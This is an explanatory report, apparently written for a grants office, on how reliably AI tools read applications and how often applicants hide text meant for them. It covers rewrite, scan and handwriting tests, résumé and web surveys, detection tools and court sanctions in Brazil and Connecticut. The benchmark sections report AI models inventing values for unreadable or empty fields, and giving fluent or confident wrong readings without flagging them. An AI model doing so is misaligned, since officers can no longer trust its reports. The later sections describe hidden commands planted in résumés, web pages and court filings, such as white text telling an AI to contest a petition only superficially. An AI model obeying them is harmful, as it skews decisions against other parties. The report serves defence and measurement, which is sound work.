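Four of the seven were decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. These probabilities helped show which decisions a rewrite might change. Rewrites changed only 0.9% of the quarter of row decisions in which one such model, Jev, was most confident. GPT-6 Luna's stated confidence was much less useful, since rewrites changed 22.5% of its most confident quarter. Reversing the order of the permitted answers also changed 23% of the row decisions made by the decision version of GPT-6 Luna, nearly always in favour of whichever answer now came first. A grants office could easily test for this by listing its priorities as "low, medium, high"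 instead of "high, medium, low".

### Scans, photographs and small print

Results can also vary when a model reads text from an image. *VISTA-Bench* (2026) compared the same questions as text and as images and found that one strong model scored 3.1 percentage points lower with images overall. The gap grew to 7.7 percentage points for small type (9-point) and 9.2 for a font that imitates brush handwriting, but almost disappeared for large, clean type.

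Real damage to a page image causes larger losses in accuracy than simulated damage. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) tested 58 models on 1,475 pages in three versions: a clean image, one with simulated damage, and one that had been through a phone camera, a photocopier or a messaging app. The models' average score for text, formulas and tables, out of 100, fell by 3.34 points with simulated damage and 11.61 with real damage. An office that tests its tool by blurring clean pages may therefore overestimate how well the tool will read real photographs and copies.

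TeleOCR scored highest on clean pages, with 87.16, but fell to 69.08 on real captures, where Gemini 3.6 Flash came first with 75.73, down from 79.97. *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* (2026), which covers 18 models, also reports that accuracy on clean images does not guarantee robustness, and that damage affects charts and tables much more than ordinary documents. Budgets are usually tables, so a tool that reads an applicant's letter well may still misread the budget.

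The software that reads a scan can matter more than the model that answers questions about it. In *When Harness Beats Scale, and When Reading Beats Both* (2026), a model scored 0.825 out of 1 on questions about clean digital files. On simulated scans, it scored 0.244 with text from Tesseract, an older OCR program, and 0.756 when a vision-language model, which processes images directly, transcribed the pages. The vision-language model did well partly because it restored damaged reference codes from context. It did worse on dirtier real scans, where it could not infer the codes from context. An applicant's bank account number cannot be inferred from context either.

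Sometimes the model never receives the small details in an image. Vohra and Xu (2026), in *Know When to Zoom*, found that commercial services shrink or reject large images before the model receives them. Claude's service reduces a 12-megapixel photograph, a common size for a phone, from 4,000 to 2,212 pixels wide. Cutting large photographs into as many as nine overlapping tiles, which a provider can do without changing the model, raised accuracy on questions about small details by 11.1 to 14.5 percentage points for Claude and Gemini models.

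### Handwriting and text that nobody can read

*WildHandBench* (2026) contains 500 difficult handwritten documents, mostly in Chinese. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues found that the best of 18 models scored 71.85 out of 100, compared with 77.09 for people working without help. The best models did slightly better than people on running text but much worse on tables, where they scored 60.44 and people scored 74.78.

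People and models also made different kinds of mistakes. The researchers used a separate language model to check whether each wrong reading was more predictable than the correct one, which would suggest that the reader had guessed from context. The wrong reading was more predictable in 63% to 91% of the models' errors and 49% of the people's. People tended to transcribe only what they could make out, while models produced fluent text, which makes their mistakes harder for an officer to notice than a gap would be.

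For a grants office, a tool's best response to an unreadable amount is to leave the field empty and alert the officer. *From Handwriting to Structured Data* (Pather, Fouché and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on handwritten South African maternity forms. When a model could not interpret a field, it left the field blank, chose the closest plausible value or invented something, without reporting the problem. With only a blank, the officer cannot tell an unreadable entry from one that the applicant never filled in.

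*RxScribe Bench* (Somil, Saini and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 200 handwritten prescriptions from Indian clinics. Four models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, left 19% to 24% of the hard-to-read fields blank, although human annotators had read them. The models also filled in 7% to 21% of the fields that were empty on the page. The two that attempted the largest number of hard-to-read fields also invented the most values for empty ones. A provider that tunes its tool to leave fewer gaps may therefore get more invented entries.

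Models do better when explicitly asked whether they can read something. Vohra and Xu showed seven models printed codes that were far too small to read, and the models rarely claimed to have read them. Questions about photographs were harder, even though the models could answer "not enough detail to tell". Claude and Gemini models chose that answer about half the time when shrinking had probably removed the detail. Gemini models gave a confident wrong answer in another 43% to 48% of these cases, compared with 5% to 9% for Claude models. A stated confidence score can therefore be a useful warning or nearly worthless, depending on which company made the model.

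### Very long files

Long files can fail simply because they exceed a service's size limit. In *An Empirical Study of VLM Pipelines for Long-Document QA*, Ak, Mohta and colleagues (2026) sent whole PDFs to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Accuracy was 42.6 percentage points lower for documents of 125 to 150 pages than for those of 50 to 75, mostly because the service rejected oversized requests. When software first selected the five most relevant pages, accuracy varied by at most five points across all lengths. A rejected file is safer than a wrong summary, provided the tool shows the officer the error.

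Newer models handle whole files better, but length still affects them. *VELD-QA* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 did better when given every page than when given three selected pages. The gain was 5 to 8 percentage points for documents of up to 100 pages and 1.6 to 3.5 points for longer ones. Even the best results with all pages were 2.3 to 4.8 points below those of models given exactly the right pages. *XL-DocBench* (2026) found a decline with length even in models that accept a million tokens, so cut-off text cannot be the only cause.

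Where a fact appears in a document also affects whether a tool uses it. *General Decision Models* (2026) placed a supporting sentence at different points in a long text and found that three models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, used it least when it was near the middle. An applicant who attaches ninety pages may disclose a conflict of interest on page 45, where the tool is most likely to overlook it, without intending to hide it.

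### Minority languages

A tool must first recognise a document's writing system. Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2026) tested 14 systems on 158 scripts in *GlotOCR Bench*. The best one transcribed 95.3% of samples in the Latin alphabet almost perfectly, and 82.7% in nine other common scripts such as Arabic and Cyrillic. In the remaining 148, which include historical scripts but also Khmer, Sinhala and Armenian, no system transcribed more than 7.7% of samples this accurately. The systems rarely indicated that they could not read the text. Given Gujarati, for example, a model might produce fluent text in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. An officer who reads neither script would have no reason to question the result.

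An AI model may score the same content differently depending on its language, even when it can read all the languages involved. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) gave eight AI evaluators the same chatbot answers in 23 languages, translated by professionals. The evaluators gave higher scores to languages with less text on the web, such as Hindi and Hebrew, and lower scores to English, French and Italian. With a single pass mark, acceptance rates differed between languages by up to 43 percentage points. Within any one language, the evaluators still usually picked the better of two answers.

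Applicants who write in a minority language could thus lose when the tool misreads their scans and gain when it scores their typed text, and these errors will not reliably cancel out. The pattern may also differ between grant applications and chatbot answers, so an office that receives applications in several languages should have a few translated and compare the scores.

### Fifty grant applications in three formats

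The grants office can run a metamorphic test of its own in a few days. It picks 50 past applications that arrived as typed PDFs. Staff print and scan each one, saving the scan as a plain image so that the tool cannot rely on an invisible text layer, and copy the same content into a spreadsheet. A colleague checks that the three versions match. The office then runs all of them through the tool, and runs the PDFs a second time to find out how often the rating changes when nothing else does. Suppose it gets these results, which are invented for illustration:

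| Version | Applications rated "high" | Ratings that differ from the first PDF run |
|---|---|---|
| PDF, first run | 15 | – |
| PDF, second run | 15 | 2 |
| Scan | 15 | 7 |
| Spreadsheet | 14 | 11 |

The number of high ratings hardly changed, so a monthly report would not reveal a problem. But with the scans, three applications lost a high rating, three others gained one, and one fell from medium to low. With the spreadsheets, five lost a high rating, four gained one, and two switched between medium and low. Four applications had rating changes in both versions, so the format affected 14 different applications (7 + 11 − 4), or 28%.

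The second PDF run shows that about two results in 50 change even when the file format stays the same. With only 50 applications, the difference between 7 changes for scans and 2 for PDFs could be chance, but the difference between 11 for spreadsheets and 2 probably is not. The observed rate for spreadsheets is 22%, though the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 13% to 35%. The office could test another 100 scans before deciding whether to worry about them, and meanwhile convert spreadsheets to text and repeat that part of the test.

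Officers need to read only the 14 applications whose ratings changed to find out which version the tool got wrong, and why. They should also read a few of the other 36, because a mistake the tool makes in every format would not change the rating.

The office can add ten scans in which it has blurred the requested amount until no colleague can read it. The correct output for these scans is an empty field and a warning. Any number the tool enters is invented, even if it looks reasonable.

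## Hidden text in real documents, and the filters that look for it

The grants office can test how its tool handles a planted command or a blurred scan, but its risk also depends on how many applicants hide text, which experiments cannot measure. The most detailed count so far comes from recruitment, where job applicants were hiding keywords from human readers before employers used language models.

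### Hidden text in 196,682 résumés

In a May 2026 study, Zhang and colleagues searched 196,682 real résumés from hireEZ, a recruitment software company. Of these, 83,277 came from a product that matches applicants to jobs and dated from July 2024 to November 2025. The other 113,405 came from several applicant tracking systems, which employers use to store and sort applications, and went back to July 2019. Their software flagged hidden text that looked like deliberate manipulation in 993 résumés from the matching product (1.19%) and 1,037 from the tracking systems (0.91%).

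More than 90% of the flagged résumés contained data injection, most often a hidden list of skills. Others contained invented experience, extra qualifications or requirements copied from the job advertisement. Only about 140 résumés, or 0.07% of the total, contained a command. All the commands were in ordinary readable language, and Zhang and colleagues found none of the machine-optimised text common in laboratory attacks.

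In the tracking systems, the share of flagged résumés stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from 2019 to 2023. It rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. The share in the matching product also fell, from about 1.5% in mid-2024 to about 1.0% in late 2025. The researchers suspect that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise and that fear of getting caught caused the fall, but they had no data to test either explanation. The early figures show that much of today's rate predates ChatGPT. The earlier applicants were trying to influence keyword searches, and the same trick now also reaches language models.

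Duke University, where some of the researchers work, described the trend by the number of résumés with hidden text rather than their share. *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026) reports that this number rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025. If the share fell by about a third while the number rose sevenfold, the total number of résumés must have grown about tenfold. The software had many more hostile files to process, although any given résumé was less likely to be one of them.

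Hidden text appeared in résumés across industries and career levels. Technology workers had the most cases, mainly because they sent the most résumés, and their rate was close to average. Some of the differences between groups rest on fewer than ten cases. Employers therefore have little reason to check only certain kinds of applicant, and Zhang and colleagues warn against using the group figures to prejudge anyone.

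### Two ways to find text that people cannot see

Zhang and colleagues built two detectors. The first applies simple visual rules to each piece of text in a PDF, checking the size of the letters, their contrast with the background, and whether they leave a noticeable mark on the displayed page. About 2% of résumés break at least one rule. A language model then reads only the flagged passages and judges whether each is an attempt at manipulation or an accident.

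The second detector gives a vision-language model the extracted text and pictures of the pages, and asks which words are missing from the pictures. This can reveal hiding methods that no rule covers, but it took about 25 seconds per résumé, compared with 1.4 seconds for the first detector, and cost 134 times as much. It also often timed out on very long résumés.

Both detectors produced results for 62,029 résumés from the matching product. The researchers then checked samples by hand. They counted a résumé as hostile only if the passage was in the file, was hard or impossible to see, and looked like a deliberate attempt to influence screening software.

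| Result | Résumés | Checked by hand | Confirmed as hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors flagged it | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Only the visual rules and model check flagged it | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Only the page comparison flagged it | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither flagged it | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

Based on these samples, the estimated precision, or share of flagged files that are hostile, was 86.1% for the first detector and 92.7% for the page comparison. Zhang and colleagues used the first detector for the full count because it cost about $20 to run on all the résumés, compared with an estimated $2,680 for the page comparison.

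The hand checks do not fully support their claim that about 1% is a conservative lower bound. The 2,030 flagged résumés include false positives. If the precision of 86.1% holds for both collections, about 1,750 of them are hostile, or 0.9% of the total. But the detectors may have missed many more than the small audit suggests. The audit found no hostile files among 100 unflagged ones, so the 95% upper bound on the share of unflagged files that are hostile is about 3%, or roughly 1,800 résumés. The two detectors together correctly found about 720. The true rate in this group could therefore be from about 1.2% to 4%.

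### Why other reported rates are so different

Some companies report far more hidden text. The staffing firm ManpowerGroup finds it in about 100,000 résumés a year, or roughly 10% of those it scans with AI, according to The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025), a syndicated New York Times article. In *Can AI ‘prompt-injections’ actually help you land a job interview?* (Dodds, 2025), the firm's head of data analytics gave a lower estimate, a "single digit percentage", for all its résumés. Greenhouse, a hiring platform that processes about 300 million applications a year, estimated that 1% of the résumés it reviewed in the first half of 2025 contained a trick.

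Job seekers report much more hidden text. In a survey for Greenhouse's *An AI Trust Crisis* (2025), 41% of 1,200 US job seekers said they had used it to get past AI filters, and 22% of US hiring managers said they had caught an applicant doing so.

The lowest figure comes from the job site Indeed. In *RAPIDS*, Augey, Levy and Akdemir (2026) describe a monitoring system that samples 5% of the résumés uploaded each day and uses a language model to look for commands. It found them in at least 0.01% of résumés.

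| Source | What it counted | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augey and colleagues | Commands to AI | Sampled uploads to Indeed | At least 0.01% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Hidden commands only | 196,682 résumés | About 0.07% |
| Zhang and colleagues | All hidden text that looked deliberate | 196,682 résumés | About 1% |
| Greenhouse's platform estimate | Résumés with a trick | Résumés reviewed in early 2025 | 1% |
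| ManpowerGroup | Hidden text | Résumés scanned with its AI system | About 10% |
| Greenhouse's survey | People who say they have used hidden text | 1,200 US job seekers | 41% |

Definitions explain much of the gap between Indeed and hireEZ. Counting only commands lowers the hireEZ rate from about 1% to 0.07%, and Indeed's figure is a minimum. Definitions explain less of ManpowerGroup's 10%, because only about 2% of résumés at hireEZ broke any of the visual rules, even before the model check removed the harmless ones. ManpowerGroup may scan an unusual selection of résumés, or its software may flag more kinds of text, but neither article gives enough detail to tell.

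The survey counts people, while the other figures count files. If 41% of job seekers each hid text in one of every 40 applications, only about 1% of applications would contain hidden text. Some people may also have misunderstood the question. Career advice in Dartmouth's *The new arms race* (2025) distinguishes falsification from honest tailoring, such as describing real skills in the employer's terms. A job seeker who had added keywords for the software might have answered yes without hiding anything.

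Most of these figures come from companies that sell or use screening software, and hireEZ has built both of the study's detectors into its product. The hireEZ study is still the best starting point for the grants office, because it explains what the researchers counted and how often their detectors were wrong. But clubs and small businesses may behave differently from job seekers, so the office would need to check a sample of its own files.

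### Instructions hidden in web pages

Document tools sometimes open web pages too, for example to check an applicant's website. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses in a public archive from October 2025 for phrases typical of commands to AI. It confirmed such commands on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Two further sources brought the total to 15,387 commands on 11,722 pages.

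About 70% of the commands were in parts of a page a browser never displays, such as comments in the code, descriptions meant for search engines, and headers the server sends with the page. Formatting hid many of the others, so visitors could not see about 87% of all the commands. The commands also tended to last. Of the affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, about 66% already had a command in that copy.

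Many of the commands were defensive. About 4,100 were meant to stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material, and 3,100 were meant to expose automated visitors. Another 1,500 were meant to improve the reputation of a product, source or person, including 48 that promoted a job candidate. Even a defensive command could cause trouble for the grants office. If a sports club's website contains a command for AI systems to produce nonsense, a tool that visits the site might include nonsense in its summary, although the club only wanted to keep data collectors away.

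The web study's rate is a minimum, because its search could miss disguised commands, commands in other languages and text inside images. The search did not cover data injection, so the rate cannot be compared with the 1% for résumés.

### What a filter loses when it reads only text

The web search first produced 31,206 matches, and Khodayari and colleagues rejected about half of them. Many came from tutorials, news articles and code examples that discussed prompt injection without attempting it. A filter that looks only at words also has difficulty distinguishing documents that discuss prompt injection from those that attempt it.

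Many document pipelines flatten a PDF into plain text before any filter checks it. Flattening discards the position, colour and size of the words, along with the file's layers and annotations. If one club prints a list of its accreditations visibly on the page and another hides the same list, the two lists are identical after flattening. A filter that receives only this text has to flag both or neither, however good its model is.

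Zhang and colleagues tested three general-purpose detectors on the extracted text of 10,000 résumés, 100 of them hostile. PromptGuard caught five of the hostile résumés and PromptArmor seven. DataSentinel caught 87, but it flagged more than 9,000 of the 10,000 files. PromptGuard and PromptArmor are designed to find explicit commands, so they were unlikely to catch hidden lists of skills.

Training a text filter on résumés helps it find commands. In a test with artificial attacks, Augey and colleagues used such training to raise the share of commands that one small model caught from 2% to 95%. Even a list of 35 phrases caught 37% of the real commands in their collection, but almost none of the artificial ones, many of which were disguised. The hardest real commands to catch were very short. A blunt request to be hired could be an attack or a sincere plea, and GPT-5 mini also missed one. This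 training would not help against data injection.

A filter can look for hidden text in the PDF itself, before the pipeline reduces it to plain text and loses the evidence that anything was hidden. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) describes a tool that first looks for passages resembling commands. It then renders that part of the page as an image, reads the image with OCR, and reports any words that are in the file but not in the image. The tool found the hidden command in all 26 files that Murray made to test different hiding methods. On 3,402 real documents, including research papers, CVs and theses, its false positive rate was about 0.09%.

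That rate is low partly because the tool reports a passage only if it is invisible and resembles a command, so most data injection would get through. Murray also found that OCR could read some text that was too faint for people to read, and had to blur low-contrast areas before the comparison.

Flattening a web page into plain text can also make a model more likely to follow a hidden command. Khodayari and colleagues tested 13 models, which followed the commands in 3.9% of trials when given pages as plain text and in 1.1% when the input kept the structure of the displayed page.

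The grants office could instead turn every page into an image and give the model only the text that OCR reads from it. Most hidden text would then never reach the model. But there would be more reading errors, and the office would not learn which applicants had hidden something unless it also kept the original files and compared them with the images.

### A benchmark with matched innocent files

In *CrackedPDFs*, Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) tested whether a detector does better when it uses both the text and the structure of a PDF. They generated 29,322 files from 4,983 one-page documents, such as invoices, memos and course handouts. Of these files, 9,774 contained hidden commands. The rest were harmless, and some were matched to hostile files made from the same document.

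The matched files guard against a common problem with artificial data. A program that plants thousands of commands may leave other traces in the files, and a detector can score well by recognising those traces. Thienpreecha and Subramanian also kept all versions of a document together, so that no detector was trained on one version and tested on another.

The combined detector caught 971 of the 973 hostile files in the test, a recall of 99.8%. Recall is the share of hostile files that a detector catches. It also flagged 78 of the 1,946 harmless files, a false positive rate of 4.0%, so its precision was 971 out of 1,049, or 92.6%. The F1 score combines precision and recall in one number between 0 and 1:

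F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Detector | What it used | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Combined detector | Text and structure | 0.960 |
| Two detectors trained on structure | Structure only | 0.502 and 0.651 |
| PromptGuard | Extracted text only | 0.390 |
| Word-frequency classifier | Extracted text only | 1.000, but invalid |

PromptGuard caught only 25.2% of the hostile files. The word-frequency classifier caught all of them with no false positives, but Thienpreecha and Subramanian rejected this result because the classifier had learned to rely on artificial phrases. These included fixed marker words that their generator had put around each planted command and that real attackers would not use. The researchers removed the markers before training the combined detector. When they retrained that detector with randomly shuffled labels, its F1 fell to 0.500, which suggests that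 its original score did not come from a flaw in the test procedure.

The average false positive rate was 4%, but it differed widely between the two kinds of harmless file. On just the hostile files and their matched variants, the combined detector was right 95.9% of the time. Nearly all of the 78 false positives must therefore have been matched variants, so the rate was about 8% for those and close to zero for clean originals. An office that receives many PDFs with an unusual structure could see false alarms on more than 4% of its harmless files.

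The benchmark also lacks scanned documents, attackers who adapt to the detector, and the kind of data injection that dominates real résumés. The detector did worse than guessing on one family of attacks that was not in its training data, in which the layout of innocent-looking text spells out a message. It rated the hostile file as more suspicious than its harmless match in only 42% of those pairs.

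### Innocent reasons for invisible text

An honest applicant can easily send a file with invisible text, such as the searchable layer that scanning software adds. Accessible PDFs also contain tags for screen readers, including image descriptions that do not appear on the page. A filter that treated every mismatch between the visible page and the file's text as hostile would penalise clubs that made their applications accessible to blind readers.

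The false positives in the hireEZ study included decorative text in the background colour, fragments of watermarks left by conversion software, and oddly formatted headers and footers. In other cases no text was hidden, and the vision-language model wrongly flagged visible words as missing from the page.

Even when hidden text is deliberate, the applicant may not have added it. Kingery reports that some job seekers may have used templates without knowing they contained hidden text. ManpowerGroup's data chief told Dodds that recruiters or résumé services could have added it, since some of them earn money when an applicant succeeds. Grant applicants also hire consultants and borrow templates, so the same could happen to them. Murray found an academic paper whose hidden command was meant to catch reviewers who secretly used AI.

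### Why most flagged applications would be innocent

Suppose 1% of the grants office's 10,000 monthly applications are hostile. The office buys a filter with 96% recall and a false positive rate of 4%, similar to the rate in the CrackedPDFs test. The filter catches 96 of the 100 hostile files and misses four. It also flags 396 of the 9,900 harmless files. An officer therefore receives 492 flagged applications, only about one in five of which are hostile.

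The filter is right about 96% of both kinds of file, but there are 99 times as many innocent files as hostile ones. If *h* is the hostile share of all files, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate, the hostile share of flagged files is:

*hr* / (*hr* + (1 − *h*)*f*)

The result depends heavily on *h* and *f*, as these versions of the example show. All of them assume 10,000 files and 96% recall.

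| Hostile share | False positive rate | Hostile files caught | Innocent files flagged | Hostile share of flagged files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4% | About 10 | About 400 | 2% |
| 1% | 4% | 96 | 396 | 20% |
| 10% | 4% | 960 | 360 | 73% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 96 | About 10 | 91% |

In the original example, raising the recall to 100% would catch only four more hostile files, while lowering the false positive rate to 0.1% would prevent about 386 false alarms. A buyer should therefore ask for a filter's false positive rate on documents like the buyer's own, as well as its recall.

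A high precision figure can be misleading if the test set contained a much larger share of hostile files than an office normally receives. The best version of Indeed's system had a precision of 98.2% on real résumés, but Augey and colleagues had deliberately chosen a set in which almost 9% were hostile. The system wrongly flagged three of the 1,777 innocent résumés, or 0.17%. If one résumé in 10,000 were hostile, that rate would produce about 17 false alarms for each hostile résumé.

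Some recruiters reject anyone whose résumé contains hidden text. One told The New York Times that she finds such text almost every week. If the grants office automatically rejected every flagged application, it would turn away 396 innocent applicants to stop 96 hostile ones. Reading all 492 flagged files would be slower but feasible, taking 41 hours a month at five minutes per file.

A second check can reduce this work. hireEZ's first detector and Indeed's system use a fast filter to choose which files a language model examines more closely. If a second check kept 95% of the hostile files and cleared 90% of the innocent ones, the grants officer would receive about 131 files, about 70% of them hostile. The officer would also work faster if the software showed the hidden passage beside the page, because a scanner's hidden copy of the visible words looks quite different from a list of awards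 that appears nowhere on the page.

### What the counts leave out

A count of hidden text includes only what the detectors can find. The hireEZ detectors look for differences between what a page shows and the text in its file, so they would miss a false claim in plain view. They could also miss a hiding method that gets past both the visual rules and the vision-language model. If the measured rate falls, fewer applicants might be hiding text, or more of them might have learned to avoid detection. The résumé figures cannot be used to estimate how common hidden text is in court filings or loan applications. Brazilian courts have detected hidden commands in filings, but individual cases do not establish a rate.

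The counts also cannot show whether hidden text changed any decision. Zhang and colleagues had no record of who got an interview, and for ethical reasons they did not try the hidden passages on live screening systems. They also did not test which of their 2,030 résumés would have succeeded, though experiments show that some models follow such text and others mostly ignore it.

Stories from applicants are weak evidence that hidden text works. One graduate told The New York Times that she got one interview from about 60 applications with her normal résumé, and six from about 30 after adding hidden commands. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, but she sent the two sets at different times and perhaps to different kinds of employer. Reporters are also more likely to hear from people who think the trick worked. Recruitment experts told Dodds that it usually fails against modern systems,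 although some of them work for companies that would like applicants to believe this.

The grants office could measure the effect of hidden text on its own tool. For each application with confirmed hidden text, staff could make a copy without the hidden passage and run both versions through it several times. If the original consistently gets "high" and the copy "medium", the passage changed the rating. To find out whether it would also have changed the award, the office could give the two summaries to different officers, without telling them which version they had, and compare their decisions.

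## Incidents in courts and office software

Unlike most counts of hidden text, court cases reveal who wrote the text and what happened afterwards, because a judge can question the person responsible and publish the answer. Since May 2026, courts in Brazil and the United States have punished people for hiding commands in filings. Security researchers have also shown that attackers could use planted text to steal data through Microsoft's office software or change the figures in a report. None of these cases includes a confirmed change to a court's decision or a confirmed loss by a Microsoft customer.

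### Parauapebas: hidden text in a labour claim

Brazil's labour courts use a generative AI tool called Galileu to help judges draft decisions. The regional labour court for Rio Grande do Sul (TRT-4) built it, and the labour courts' national council later adopted it for the whole country. In Parauapebas, a city in the northern state of Pará, two lawyers filed a claim worth R$842,500 for a worker seeking severance pay, overtime and hazard pay. Their petition contained an instruction, in white text on a white background, for any AI to contest the petition only superficially and not to challenge its documents.

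Accounts differ on who found the text. In *Quando a petição vira armadilha*, Sagin writes that the judge found it while studying the file, whereas the courts credit the software. According to TRT-4's notice, translated in AI Incident Database's *Report 7314* (2026), Galileu detected the hidden passage, displayed a prominent alert and did not process the passage. The judge examined the text before taking any action. The regional court that covers Pará published a similar account, which the National Council of Justice cites in its technical note to the country's courts, CNJ's *Nota Técnica* (2026). Sagin's version is partly compatible with the courts' account, since he describes the judge changing the font colour to reveal the text. The court sources establish that Galileu's alert came first and that the judge then confirmed it.

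The lawyers' intended target is less clear. Both court notices and Bush and Gray's *Prompt Injection Hacking* describe the text as an attempt to manipulate Galileu. But the text named no particular tool, and its wording fits the other side's AI better than the court's, because contesting a petition is the defendant's job. A defence lawyer might well paste the petition into a chatbot and ask for a defence, which a judge's assistant has no reason to write. Sagin thinks the text could have affected either side's AI, and Jetstream Security's *AI Advisory* also mentions opposing counsel as a possible target.

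Galileu's filter protects only its users. A defence lawyer using an ordinary chatbot would have received the same file without an alert. The defendant in this case never responded to the claim, so there was no defence for the text to weaken.

On 12 May 2026, Judge Luiz Carlos de Araújo Santos Junior fined the two lawyers 10% of the claim's value, or about R$84,250 (roughly $16,500). The law allowed up to 20%. Sagin reports that the judge weighed how serious the conduct was and the need for deterrence against the lack of concrete harm to the proceedings. The judge also reported the lawyers to the state bar and to the regional court's disciplinary office. The worker was not fined and won part of the claim.

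Two points of law in the judgment could affect later cases. Brazilian procedure normally leaves the punishment of lawyers to the bar, but the judge held that this protection does not cover sabotage of the justice system. He also held that the offence was complete once the lawyers had filed the hidden command, so a court can punish an attempt without showing that any AI read the command.

The case is good evidence that Galileu can catch a plain command in invisible text. It does not show how many such passages Galileu has missed, or how often it flags harmless files. Other Brazilian courts may have less protection. Sagin concludes from public documentation that most of their systems rely on human review, logs and training, and do not remove hidden text from incoming PDFs.

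### Later cases in Brazil

Other Brazilian judges soon faced similar filings. In Sousa, Paraíba, a judge imposed fines totalling R$32,800 on a lawyer over signs of AI manipulation. PB Agora's *Caso inédito* (2026) reports that an appeal judge refused in June to suspend the decision. The appeal judge was ruling on an urgent request, so the wider dispute may have continued.

OECD's *Lawyer Sanctioned for Prompt Injection Attempt to Manipulate Court AI System* describes a second case involving Galileu, in which a lawyer in Salvador, Bahia, hid a command in a legal document to influence the tool. Galileu detected the command, and the regional labour court imposed fines and called for further investigation. This account is weaker evidence than the notices on Parauapebas because an AI system wrote it from news coverage. It supports the claim that Galileu caught a second attempt, but it doesn't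 establish what the hidden text asked for or whether the lawyer disputed the finding.

Brazil's Supreme Federal Court, which hears constitutional cases, dealt with its first prompt injection in September. Agência Brasil's *Zanin manda investigar uso de IA para burlar sistema do STF* (2026) reports that a tool built by the court's technology department to detect malicious interference found the command. Macia (2026), in *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado em primeiro caso*, reports that the lawyer admitted the attempt and blamed it on "anguish". Justice Cristiano Zanin denied using AI to write his votes. If he didn't use it, the command could not have changed his vote even if the tool had missed it. On 1 October, Maia (2026), in *Moraes multa advogado do 8 de janeiro por uso de prompt injection*, reported that Justice Alexandre de Moraes had fined a lawyer R$5,000 for using prompt injection.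 The lawyer represented a person accused over the attack on Brazil's government buildings on 8 January 2023.

These fines differ greatly, partly because the Parauapebas judge based his on the value of the claim. Even his fine may deter lawyers only modestly. If courts discovered one in ten such attempts, a fine of 10% of the claim's value would cost a dishonest lawyer an average of 1% of that value per attempt. Professional discipline could deter them much more, since a lawyer who loses the right to practise loses all future work.

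### The Superior Court's search of its own files

The Superior Court of Justice (STJ) is Brazil's highest court for most non-constitutional questions of federal law. A few days after the Parauapebas judgment, it announced that it had found hidden commands in petitions already in its files. According to the CNJ, the STJ planned to map the attempts so that it could consider procedural penalties and investigate possible administrative and criminal liability.

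The court was expanding its use of AI at the time. STJ's *Reunião da Comissão de Tecnologia da Informação, Inteligência Artificial e Segurança Cibernética* (2026), the minutes of a 12 August committee meeting, records 32 completed training courses for judges' offices on Logos, the court's AI assistant. According to the minutes, the court was already using its new AI computers to analyse prompt injection.

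*STJ encontra comandos ocultos em pelo menos 40 peças processuais* (Bonin, 2026) reported that the search had found hidden commands in at least 40 filings by November. One lawyer could account for several of them. The rate depends on how many filings were searched. Forty in 4,000 would be 1%, similar to the share of résumés with hidden text, while 40 in 4 million would be 0.001%.

The search is valuable because it did not depend on anyone becoming suspicious. It could find old commands that had failed, that had worked, or that no AI had ever read, but the count does not distinguish between them. To tell them apart, the court would need to know which filings its staff had put through an AI tool and what the tool had written.

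### Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group

In the Connecticut case, Matthew Elliott, who had no lawyer, sued a weight-loss surgery company in October 2025, alleging privacy violations and discrimination. No AI tool at the court was involved at that point. In late July 2026, he filed documents with instructions in tiny white type for any AI that read the filing to agree with it and to treat a clerk's earlier ruling against him as an error.

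404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* reports that someone at the court noticed that a filing from Elliott had more white space than his others, and found the hidden text. The judge, Walter Spader Jr., ordered Elliott to explain himself and warned him not to conceal text again. Elliott hid more text anyway, including on the morning of the hearing. The later passages contained jokes and a link to a video, not commands to AI.

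Elliott said he had been auditing the court. Some of its orders had consisted of the single word "denied", and he wanted to know whether anybody had read his filings. In an email to 404 Media, he argued that if the court used no AI, nobody would find his instruction, and if it did, the instruction would reveal its use of AI.

This argument is weak because a harmless hidden question would have tested for AI just as well, without telling the AI to take Elliott's side. Elliott also described two possible outcomes, but neither was the one that occurred, in which a person found the text. Spader did not find the explanation credible and pointed out that Elliott could have raised his concern about AI in visible text.

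On 6 August, Spader withdrew Elliott's permission to file electronically and required him to file on paper, but the lawsuit could continue. In *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection*, Berman quotes the judge's view that this was the narrowest measure that would reliably address the conduct. Alston Privacy describes the sanction as apparently the first of its kind in the United States.

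Connecticut had recently adopted a rule on AI in court filings that requires people to verify what an AI tool produces. The rule did not cover manipulating the input to someone else's tool, so Spader relied on the court's general power to protect its own proceedings. He compared the hidden text to a private message to a judge, which is improper because the other side cannot see it or reply. He also cited the Parauapebas judgment, which he had translated with Google's Gemini.

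The court did use AI for some work, and Spader also checked his legal authorities with an AI research tool. But he ruled out any use of AI to review filings, and he concluded that the hidden text had not affected a ruling. The company's lawyers might still have put the document into their own AI tool, and Spader noted that the command could have misled any reader's AI.

It is less certain that paper filing will prevent another attempt. Alston Privacy considers prompt injection an inherently digital tactic. Elliott replied that faint grey text could survive printing and scanning. His objection is reasonable because Murray's tests of PhantomLint showed that OCR can sometimes read text too faint for people. But white text leaves no ink on white paper, so the sanction does block the method already used.

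404 Media gave ChatGPT the motion and asked for a decision, and ChatGPT ruled against the motion. When asked afterwards about hidden text, it replied that it had noticed the command and ignored it. This was one trial with one chatbot, so it shows only that the command could fail.

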